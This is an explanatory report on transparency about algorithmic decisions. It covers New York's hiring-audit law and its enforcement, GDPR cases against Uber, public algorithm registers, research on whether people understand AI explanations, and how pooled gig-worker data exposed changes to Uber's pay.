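The women's rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, or about 0.27 to 0.60. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2, instead of the 0.8 that the employer would publish. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure would be 28%.

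Some audits had almost nothing to do with the hiring they were supposed to describe. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers usually could not tell when this had happened.

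Employers are supposed to commission a new audit every year, but the team found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. When new audits did appear, employers or auditors often posted them at the same web address as the old ones, which were then no longer available.

### The state audits the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. The department had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,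 NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

None of the 17 potential violations has been proved. If anything, though, the comparison understates non-compliance by employers, because the department drew its 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of companies with published audits. Its review therefore could not detect companies that should have published an audit and had not.

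The department otherwise relied on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The sample was small, at 12 calls according to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Still, the result makes the small number of real complaints weak evidence that employers were complying.

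The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints and more help from the city's technology office in judging which tools the law covers.

In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor gave it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. That should favour Local Law 144, but the extra money and staff do not guarantee more enforcement.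 In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described stricter enforcement as something that would follow if the department carried out the recommendations.

### Uber and the 171 drivers

European data protection authorities can investigate a company and impose much larger fines, but a case can take many years. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while suspended. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's restrictions on decisions made by computer alone, and had not adequately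 informed drivers that it made such decisions.

The case began when 171 drivers in France complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that some were suspected of taking needless detours to raise their fares. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It says that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates anyone through automated systems alone. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped. No court has yet given a final ruling on whether they occurred.

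The European Data Protection Board dates the incidents from 2018 to 2022, although Gore-Langton gives 2020 as the start. The French authority received the collective complaint in 2020, and the drivers' representatives added to it in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The French authority passed the complaint to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, and the Dutch authority opened an investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, which covers an earlier penalty from the same complaint. A driver who lost an account in 2018 therefore waited eight years for a decision that is still under appeal. The fine does not compensate drivers for lost income. The complaint may well have protected later drivers, but the drivers who brought it would have benefited more from an explanation in the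 first week of their suspension.

### Asking for an explanation

Drivers could also have requested their data from Uber under the GDPR's right of access. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly because Uber had made these requests unnecessarily complicated. The request form was deep inside the drivers' app, spread across several menus.

In the first half of 2017, before the GDPR applied, Jef Ausloos and Pierre Dewitte tested about sixty online services by sending them requests for personal data. They concluded that most services did not handle the requests adequately, and often found that companies lacked the awareness, organisation or motivation to do so. Their study covered access in general, so it provides little evidence about explanations of particular decisions.

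Dexe, Franke and colleagues looked at automated decisions more directly in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022). They recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, who asked 26 insurers how they had set the premiums. The replies had gaps and shortcomings. One possible reason is that the GDPR's wording differs between languages, so companies in different countries could reasonably disagree about what they had to explain. An insurer could also argue that setting a premium does not trigger the duty to explain, in which case a vague answer might be lawful. Neither study shows how companies respond now, because both predate the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in CK's case, which makes vague answers harder to defend when the duty applies.

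### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, so that people don't have to ask. The British government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies describe a tool, its purpose and its part in decisions. Since February 2024, government policy has required central departments to complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register of these forms held only 33 records in January 2025. Departments have added more since then, but nobody can tell from the number of records alone how many tools are missing.

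The Dutch national register opened in December 2022, but no statute required public bodies to use it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register.

The law requires New York City agencies to report the algorithmic tools they used each year for the city's register. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported tools and 39 reported none.

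Some entries are informative. The city's child welfare agency describes a model that predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm in the next two years. The agency uses it to choose about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 annual investigations for an extra quality check, and does not show the scores to the investigators. A parent could learn from this entry what the model does and what it is not used to decide.

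The 39 zeros are harder to interpret because agencies decide for themselves which tools meet the reporting criteria. An agency has to report a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. A zero can therefore mean either that an agency has no tools or that it believes none of them qualify. The police department reported three tools, but according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the law requires agencies to leave out information that would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation.

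The State Comptroller criticised New York City's management of AI in 2023, and a follow-up report in 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, relied on agencies to report their own, and had no formal process for the public to raise concerns (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). The city replied that its latest register listed a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess agencies' tools and take complaints, and a related measure would require it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use (New York City Council, 2025). The office was due by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further about the office's work.

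### Why organisations don't disclose

Some organisations fail to disclose because they don't know what to do. Cunningham and Witt report that Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell employees about certain uses of AI, but has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain and how to deliver it. Clearer rules would help such employers, but would do less about organisations that have good reasons to stay silent.

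The organisation that would have to disclose usually decides whether the duty applies, and narrow definitions make it easy to decide that it doesn't. An employer in New York can avoid the duty by giving the software's score slightly less weight. A European company can have an employee approve each decision and argue that the computer no longer decides alone. Either change might improve decisions if people take the review seriously, but an outsider can't tell whether they do, and the person affected loses the right to information either way.

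Employers in New York may also risk more by publishing an audit than by withholding it. The city can fine those that don't publish $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. But an audit with low impact ratios could help a federal agency or a rejected candidate bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise employers that breaking the city's law is safer. Never commissioning an audit may be safer still, because there would be no bad results for anyone to obtain.

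A higher maximum fine would change this calculation only if employers expected the city to catch them. The city is unlikely to catch them when enforcement depends on complaints, since a candidate who receives no notice may not know that software ranked her. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep the audits on a public website. This would stop old audits from disappearing and save researchers hundreds of hours, but it would not expose an employer that had wrongly decided it needed no audit. Vendors of hiring software know who their customers are, but Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors, and the city has little authority over those based elsewhere.

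The Comptroller's staff suggested that a more practical way to find such employers was to follow up leads from federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. They thought the law already allowed this, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood that the department had no power to start investigations itself. The department declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it also declined to research why it received so few complaints.

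## Do people understand the explanations they are given?

Suppose the lender complies with the law and the loan applicant reads its notice. She might feel that the lender has been open with her, or be able to predict what its model would do with a different application. She might notice that her £9,000 of debt includes a car loan she has already paid off, or work out that she should send proof of payment and where to send it. All of these could count as understanding, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on the rest. Many researchers rely on how satisfied people say they are. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) set out to test this practice in *Beyond Satisfaction*.

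### Feeling informed

In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of other people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies", which is no reason to go first. Fewer people accepted this empty reason when the favour was larger.

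In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a diet app. They asked 30 people with an IT background to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Both groups with explanations generally reported more trust in the app than the group without. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without did. The groups were too small for statistical tests, and the decision had low stakes.

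Later experiments have supported the finding about satisfaction, with some exceptions. Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports an experiment with puzzles in which satisfaction again did not clearly differ between the two, although empty explanations were not clearly more satisfying than none. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of an optimisation program on 213 people. The explanations raised trust whether they took the form of rules, pictures or ordinary language, but they did not raise participants' ratings of how understandable and predictable the program was.

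Bad explanations can also make people trust a system less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess which Eurovision songs were winners, and fewer followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that, in an image classification task, people underestimated a system's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. An empty explanation is probably most reassuring to people who can't tell it is empty. Most people have opinions about songs, but few loan applicants know how a lender normally weighs debt against income.

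Feeling that a decision was fair is also poor evidence of understanding it. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes an experiment in which 267 people read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. Some participants saw only a list of the information the bank had asked for. Others also saw how much each item had counted and what would have led to approval. This explanation strongly improved ratings of how well the bank had informed Kim, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain. A chance to contest the refusal improved ratings of the procedure, and accounted for 14% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors did not explain. Having a bank employee check uncertain cases made no detectable difference.

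In Yurrita Semperena's study, participants valued the chance to contest a bank's refusal of Kim's loan about equally whether or not Kim had received an explanation, although Kim would have found an unexplained refusal much harder to contest. The study measured perceptions and did not test whether participants could say why the bank had refused Kim. Participants were also judging someone else's loan, and people who have just been refused a loan themselves may rate the decision as less fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a favourable outcome increased perceived fairness more than the style of explanation did.

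Job seekers want explanations, at least in principle. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered a "meaningful explanation". Human review after a rejection raised the likelihood by 16 points, an independent bias audit by 7, and having a human make the decision by 27.

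Job seekers valued explanations and appeals about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%, which suggests they didn't want these features mainly to catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value fair procedures partly for their own sake, as a sign of respect. They add that people may also doubt that an appeal would work in a system that makes so many errors. Participants read the words "meaningful explanation" but never saw an actual explanation, so the result shows that people want explanations, and an employer could satisfy that demand with a bad one.

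*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 people about either a health wristband for older people or an algorithm that predicts whether a job seeker will find work. The group that discussed the algorithm included five job seekers and six employment counsellors. Participants had to decide whether an institution should adopt the system, and could question a researcher about it for up to half an hour. Afterwards nine were more confident in their decision, but only four thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less. One job seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it."

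That job seeker had probably learned something. A retired participant claimed a good understanding because there was a lot about AI on television at night, yet would have scored higher than the job seeker on a questionnaire.

### Predicting what a system will do

A stricter test is whether people can predict a system's output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave this test to about 1,000 people. Their model estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight facts about each one, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Every group saw the same apartments and the same estimates.

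People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-factor formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Publishing all of a model's weights can therefore make its predictions harder for readers to guess, even if the model is only a weighted sum.

Counterfactual explanations may avoid this problem because they leave out the formula. Celar and Byrne (2023) compared them with causal explanations ("because you asked for a high amount") in four experiments with 731 people. Participants thought the counterfactuals were more helpful, but predicted the AI's decisions no more accurately with them. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy more than causal explanations when participants made their own decisions on the same questions.

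Yurrita Semperena's preliminary study for the loan experiment suggests that people want more than a counterfactual. Of 58 participants, 43% preferred a counterfactual combined with the weight of each factor, and 16% preferred a counterfactual alone. These figures measure preference rather than understanding, and the eight-factor formula is a reason not to assume that more detail would have helped participants understand.

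The Social Security experiment shows that useful explanations can teach people something. After ten practice rounds, participants answered ten more questions without help. Those who had received useful explanations chose ages closer to the best ones than those who had received empty explanations. The differences between the groups accounted for about 6% of the variation in their errors. Empty explanations were no better than none. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, because it was clear in the bonuses people earned for accuracy but not in their average error.

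All the participants also saw the right answer after every practice round, whereas a refused borrower usually has only the decision on her own application to learn from and no chance to practise.

### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its errors. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The effect was small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people. Judging by the published statistics, it explained about 1% of the variation in participants' answers.

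The likely cause was information overload, and two more experiments suggest ways to reduce it. When people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula were better at correcting mistakes than in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. People could apparently use the information once they were directed to the part that mattered.

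*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites two other experiments in which explanations caused similar problems. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving their results overall. In the other study, people given LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people given only the raw data.

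Lukassen and colleagues then examined fluent written explanations of forecasts of a household's energy use, using language models in place of human readers. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the simulated readers less likely to flag unreliable predictions. This result is a reason to run the experiment with people, but it is not yet much evidence about how they would respond.

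Most participants in the human experiments had to decide whether to follow a model, as a loan officer does. A loan applicant sees only one case, so she is less able to find a fault in the model, but she is much better able to find an error in her own file. For example, she knows whether she has paid off her car, so if the notice shows her what the lender has recorded about it, she can spot a mistake without understanding the model.

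### Knowing what to do next

In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), applicants for American food benefits describe having to decipher bureaucratic decision letters and receiving reasons for refusal so vague that they could not tell what to fix. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) reports similar frustration among job seekers who received what seemed to be instant automated rejections. They suspected that software was screening for keywords, and one doubted that many applicants ever reached a person at the company. Neither study measures how common such experiences are, but their participants had faced these systems themselves, unlike most participants in experiments.

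Yurrita Semperena asked 21 people who had rented out property to imagine that a city's algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. Whatever they knew about AI, they first wanted to know why the city suspected them and what proof it had. Participants with little technical knowledge did not ask for details of the model. Those with more technical knowledge were curious about the details but often unsure how to use them in a dispute. Only people with experience of AI fairness had definite plans for using them. One participant asked for "a diagram of my case", with any further detail at the end.

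They also wanted to talk to someone at the city who could explain a term or tell them which document would settle the matter. Many wanted help from an independent third party who knew both the law and the technology. They objected to having to do this work at all, because the mistake would have been the city's.

Participants in Schmude and colleagues' study asked many questions that explanations of a model do not answer, such as why an institution wanted the system and how its staff would use it. One employment counsellor asked, "What are the options for correction?" The researchers sorted the questions into categories and compared them with an existing list that designers use to plan explanations. That list covered the model and its training data but had none of the categories about the system's purpose or its use on people. Participants who thought a system was risky were especially likely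 to ask about the intentions behind it.

Few tests of understanding check whether people know what they can do about a decision. *Better Together?* (2024) is an exception. Its participants read about Harald, an unemployed 49-year-old former waiter whom an algorithm had placed in the group least likely to find work. They had to say which group he was in, what support he would get, whether he could correct his data (he could), and whether he could appeal (he could not). Someone who answers correctly knows what Harald can do about his classification, which a satisfaction rating would not show.

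Even a true and clear reason can mislead people if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives the example of a benefit applicant who fails three conditions but is told about only one. The applicant fixes that one, applies again and is refused again, losing time and perhaps months of benefits. The paper recommends that agencies give every reason, or at least state that there are others.

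### The case against mandated disclosure

Some critics think such failures are typical of disclosure laws. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that legislators keep requiring disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people, even though it rarely improves anyone's decisions. Many disclosures are too long for people to absorb, and even short ones compete for attention with all the others people receive from banks, doctors, websites and employers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that plainer forms would solve this, because a complicated choice remains complicated even when it is described simply. They think people mostly want advice rather than data.

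Some of the best evidence on whether people understand the explanations they are given comes from privacy notices. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) had 543 university students sign up for a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent 73 seconds on average on a document that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed their data to be shared with employers and the American security services, and 98% of the students missed these clauses.

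This criticism applies most directly to laws that rely on privacy policies, such as Australia's new rule on automated decisions and the European duty to describe a system's logic in advance. People see a privacy policy when they are trying to sign up for something and nothing has gone wrong yet, so they have much less reason to read it than a refusal notice, which reaches them when they want to know why they were turned down.

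Even a motivated reader can fail to understand. One of Schmude and colleagues' job seekers was puzzled by the word "trained" and asked whether it just meant putting data in. Plain words can also be useless, as the food benefit applicants found. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) point out in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that an organisation can hide something by releasing so much material that nobody can find it. They also complain that most explanations of AI cover only the inside of the model and don't connect to anything the reader could do.

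Advocates of better design reply that this criticism applies only to bad disclosures. They can cite the line of text about odd apartments and the useful explanations in the Social Security experiment. They can also cite *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), in which job seekers tried a hiring tool that explained its decisions in conversation, and rated its fairness 40% higher than that of hiring processes they had been through before. This last result is weak because the study had no comparison group and people may be somewhat bitter about past rejections.

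*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes something closer to the advice that Ben-Shahar and Schneider say people want. An AI interface would explain a benefit decision to a claimant, then tell them what evidence would strengthen their case and how to appeal. The paper warns that the interface would have to give the agency's real reasons, not a story meant to discourage appeals. It adds that explanations written by officials carry the same risk.

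Both sides may be right about different documents. Better wording is unlikely to get many people to read a privacy policy, but it may help with a refusal notice, which the recipient has a reason to read and which only has to convey a few facts.

### Two notices for one refusal

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that American refusal notices are supposed to help people improve a later application or correct errors. Suppose the loan applicant receives a notice with the credit agency's address and the required statement about discrimination on the back.

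> Thank you for your application. We regret that we are unable to approve your request for credit at this time. The principal reasons for our decision are: income insufficient for amount of credit requested; excessive obligations in relation to income. Our decision was based in part on information from the consumer reporting agency named overleaf. The agency played no part in our decision and cannot supply specific reasons for it. You have the right to a free copy of your report if you request it within 60 days, and to dispute inaccurate or incomplete information with the agency.

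This notice would probably satisfy federal law. It is short, polite and accurate, and the applicant might well feel that she now knows why the lender refused her. She has a modest income and some debts, so nothing in the notice looks wrong and she has no particular reason to order the report.

The lender could have described the same decision differently:

> We have refused your loan application. Please check the figures we used:
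>
> - Income: £28,000 a year, from your application
> - Debts: £9,000, from your credit report (£4,000 on a credit card and £5,000 on a car loan)
>
> **If a figure is wrong,** reply to this message within 30 days and attach proof, such as a letter showing that you have repaid a loan. You do not need to apply again. A member of staff who can change the decision will review it and answer you within 10 working days. Please also tell the credit agency, because other lenders use its records.
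>
> **If the figures are right,** we would have approved this loan if you had earned £31,000 or your debts had been below £6,000. Either would have been enough. Our rules may change, so we cannot promise to approve a later application.
>
> For free help with this letter, call the advice service below, which is independent of us.

The redesigned notice is longer, and omits the type of model, its other inputs and the 0.60 threshold. It starts with the facts the applicant can check from her own knowledge, for the same reason the line about unusual apartments worked. It also states that either change would have been enough, so she won't raise her income and then discover that she also had to reduce her debts.

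| What she wants to do | Standard notice | Redesigned notice |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mistake | She has to order her credit report and compare it with her own records | She sees the car loan and knows that she has repaid it |
| Have the refusal reconsidered | She can dispute the entry with the agency, then apply again | She sends proof to the lender, which reviews the same application |
| Plan another application | She knows that more income or less debt might help, but not how much | She knows both amounts, as long as the lender's rules stay the same |
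| Challenge the lender's rule | She doesn't learn the rule | She learns part of it, but not the lender's reasons for it |

The redesigned notice would cost the lender more, mainly because someone has to read the replies. It would not help applicants who never open it, or those whose files are correct and who cannot earn more or pay off their debts. Nobody has tested the two notices against each other. A good test would be to send each notice to people whose files contain a known error and count how many get it corrected, because a satisfaction survey might show no difference.

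## How does information help people resist exploitation?

To judge whether a ride-hailing app underpays him, a driver needs to know what the passenger paid and what the company offers other drivers for the same work, but the app may not show him either figure. Unlike a borrower, who may find a mistake when she sees her file, he usually has no mistake to find, because he accepted the app's offer and received the money.

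Exploitation here means using someone's weak position to take an unfair share of the gain from a deal. The weaker party may still be better off for accepting, so a deal can be exploitative even when they consent to it.

### Two drivers and a €20 ride

Marta and Piet drive for the same company, and two passengers each pay €20 for the same trip at the same hour. Marta has rent due and would do the trip for as little as €7.50. Piet would turn down anything below €10.50. Economists call these minimums "reservation prices". The company can't observe them but can estimate them from the offers each driver has accepted and refused. It offers Marta €8 and Piet €11, and both accept.

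Leaving aside the company's other costs, a €20 trip that Marta would do for €7.50 creates a gain of €12.50. The company gets €12 of this and Marta gets 50 cents. The company would earn less if it had to offer both drivers the same amount.

| | €8 to Marta, €11 to Piet | €11 to both | €8 to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | Both | Both | Marta only |
| Company keeps | €21 | €18 | €12 |
| Marta's gain over her minimum | €0.50 | €3.50 | €0.50 |
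| Piet's gain over his minimum | €0.50 | €0.50 | None |

If the company had to offer both drivers the same one of these two rates, it would pay €11, because it needs Piet too. Separate offers earn it €3 more, all of it at Marta's expense. She gets less than Piet for the same work because she needs the money more, so she could reasonably call the offer exploitative.

Marta can't detect any of this from her own offer, because she would also see €8 if the passenger had paid only €11 or if the company paid every driver €8. If she and Piet compare records that include the fares, they can see that the company paid them differently for the same trip, but not why. Piet may have been closer to his passenger, or the company may vary its offers at random to learn how drivers respond. They would need records of many matching trips to show that particular drivers consistently get low offers, and probably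 the company's rules as well to learn why.

Buyers have the same problem in reverse. A shop that can estimate the most each customer would pay can charge close to that amount, and each customer sees only their own price.

Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was moving from flat rates to estimates for each trip, with a focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He mentioned drivers' preferences and behaviour patterns. This could be harmless, such as sending airport trips to drivers who like them. It doesn't establish that Uber estimates the least each driver will accept, and drivers have had difficulty finding out whether it does.

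### Drivers take Uber and Ola to court

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, brought the appeals in support of a small group of drivers, nearly all of them in Britain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the court treated several of the companies' practices as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for probable fraud. The drivers therefore had a right to meaningful information about the logic behind matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that drivers in the Ola case had also asked for the "earning profile" that the company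 kept on them.

The court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining these decisions. The later European ruling in CK's case is less absolute, since it requires an authority or court to weigh trade secrecy against the person's interest in the information each time.

Uber maintained that its human teams had reviewed the suspected fraud cases. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision in the case of two dismissed drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

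The rulings strengthened each driver's claim to their own data and to an explanation of the company's methods, but they did not entitle one driver to see what the company had paid another.

### What drivers found by pooling their records

Worker Info Exchange had been collecting such data from many drivers, and researchers at the University of Oxford used it to study pay. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 British drivers made between 2016 and 2024.

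Uber originally calculated fares in Britain from time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and drivers report that it had reached the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately. Uber also took fares out of drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver asked a passenger and learned that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

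The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data from Uber. Each reply contained 40 to 45 files but no number linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. The files did not include passengers' fares for the year before dynamic pricing. Fifteen drivers attended a session on what the study should measure, and asked about Uber's cut, unpaid waiting and whether pay had become harder to predict.

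Uber's average cut was still 25% after the change, as the company had said, but its median cut rose to 29%. Cuts of −10%, 29%, 29%, 35% and 42% on five trips, for example, would give these two figures. On the first trip, the company pays the driver more than the passenger paid, and it makes up the loss on the others. Uber's cut was higher on trips with higher fares, and on some it was more than half the fare. Before its other costs, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips in 2023–24, up 38% from £8.47 in 2020–22. Part of that increase may be due to inflation, since the paper describes adjusting for it in the comparison of hourly pay but not in these figures.

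Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a trip, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. They paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of this. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

Drivers also lost much of what they had learned about which trips were worth taking. To estimate how much, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on past trips and tested how well they predicted pay in later years. A score of 1 meant perfect predictions, and 0 meant predictions no better than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could perhaps learn the new patterns if Uber stopped changing them.

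The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. The sample is also very small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer their data. The finding about Uber's cut is firmer, since a variable cut is part of how dynamic pricing works.

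When earlier press reports put Uber's cut as high as 47%, the company replied that such figures did not hold when averaged over a week and that its share had been stable for years. Around the end of 2024, it began showing drivers its average cut for each week. This is an improvement, but drivers still don't see Uber's cut on each trip, and an average is the figure least likely to reveal the pattern in the study. Uber also calculates its cut differently from the researchers, after deducting passenger discounts and other companies' fees. Worker Info Exchange has used the study's findings in its campaigns, but the study contains no evidence that they have raised anyone's pay.

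Binns and colleagues based part of their approach on the Shipt Calculator, which Dana Calacci developed with workers' groups at Shipt, an American grocery delivery app. Workers used it to collect and share data on their pay. Calacci's analysis with Alex Pentland, published in 2022, found that a new pay algorithm had affected workers unevenly, much as dynamic pricing later did at Uber. A worker whose pay had fallen could not have learned from their own receipts that other workers' pay had not fallen.

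Calacci and other researchers then built a similar tool with organisers of American ride-hailing drivers. *FairFare* (2025) reports on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 in base pay, or 55% of the fare, plus $2.82 in tips. The rest covers fees, other costs and the company's profit.

This project had a clearer result for drivers. Binns and colleagues credit it with influencing Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it. The state has enforced the law since February 2025, according to *FareShare* (2025). A Colorado driver in Marta's position therefore doesn't have to file a request or join a study to see that the passenger is paying $20, but she still can't see Piet's offer.

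### Information rights for workers and their representatives

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which it adopted in 2024, would make it much easier for drivers to compare records. The text on EUR-Lex requires platforms to:

- tell workers and their representatives the main factors in automated decisions, how much each counts, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result
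- give workers free tools for exporting data about their work, and send the data directly to a third party if they ask
- let workers contact one another and their representatives privately, without monitoring them
- tell representatives, on request, the average income and weekly hours of people who work regularly through the platform

If a company used Marta's record of accepting low offers to set her pay, it should have to tell her. She could find Piet through the private channel, and they could both have their data sent to an organisation such as Worker Info Exchange. If the export includes fares, that might replace much of the work the Oxford researchers had to do. The average income would not help her much because, like Uber's weekly figure, it doesn't show the differences between drivers.

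Marta could also ask for an explanation of a particular decision and request a review, which the platform would have to answer within two weeks. The directive restricts the data a company can use to estimate her reservation price. It forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data about them when they aren't working or offering to work. But it doesn't forbid a company to learn from the offers she has accepted.

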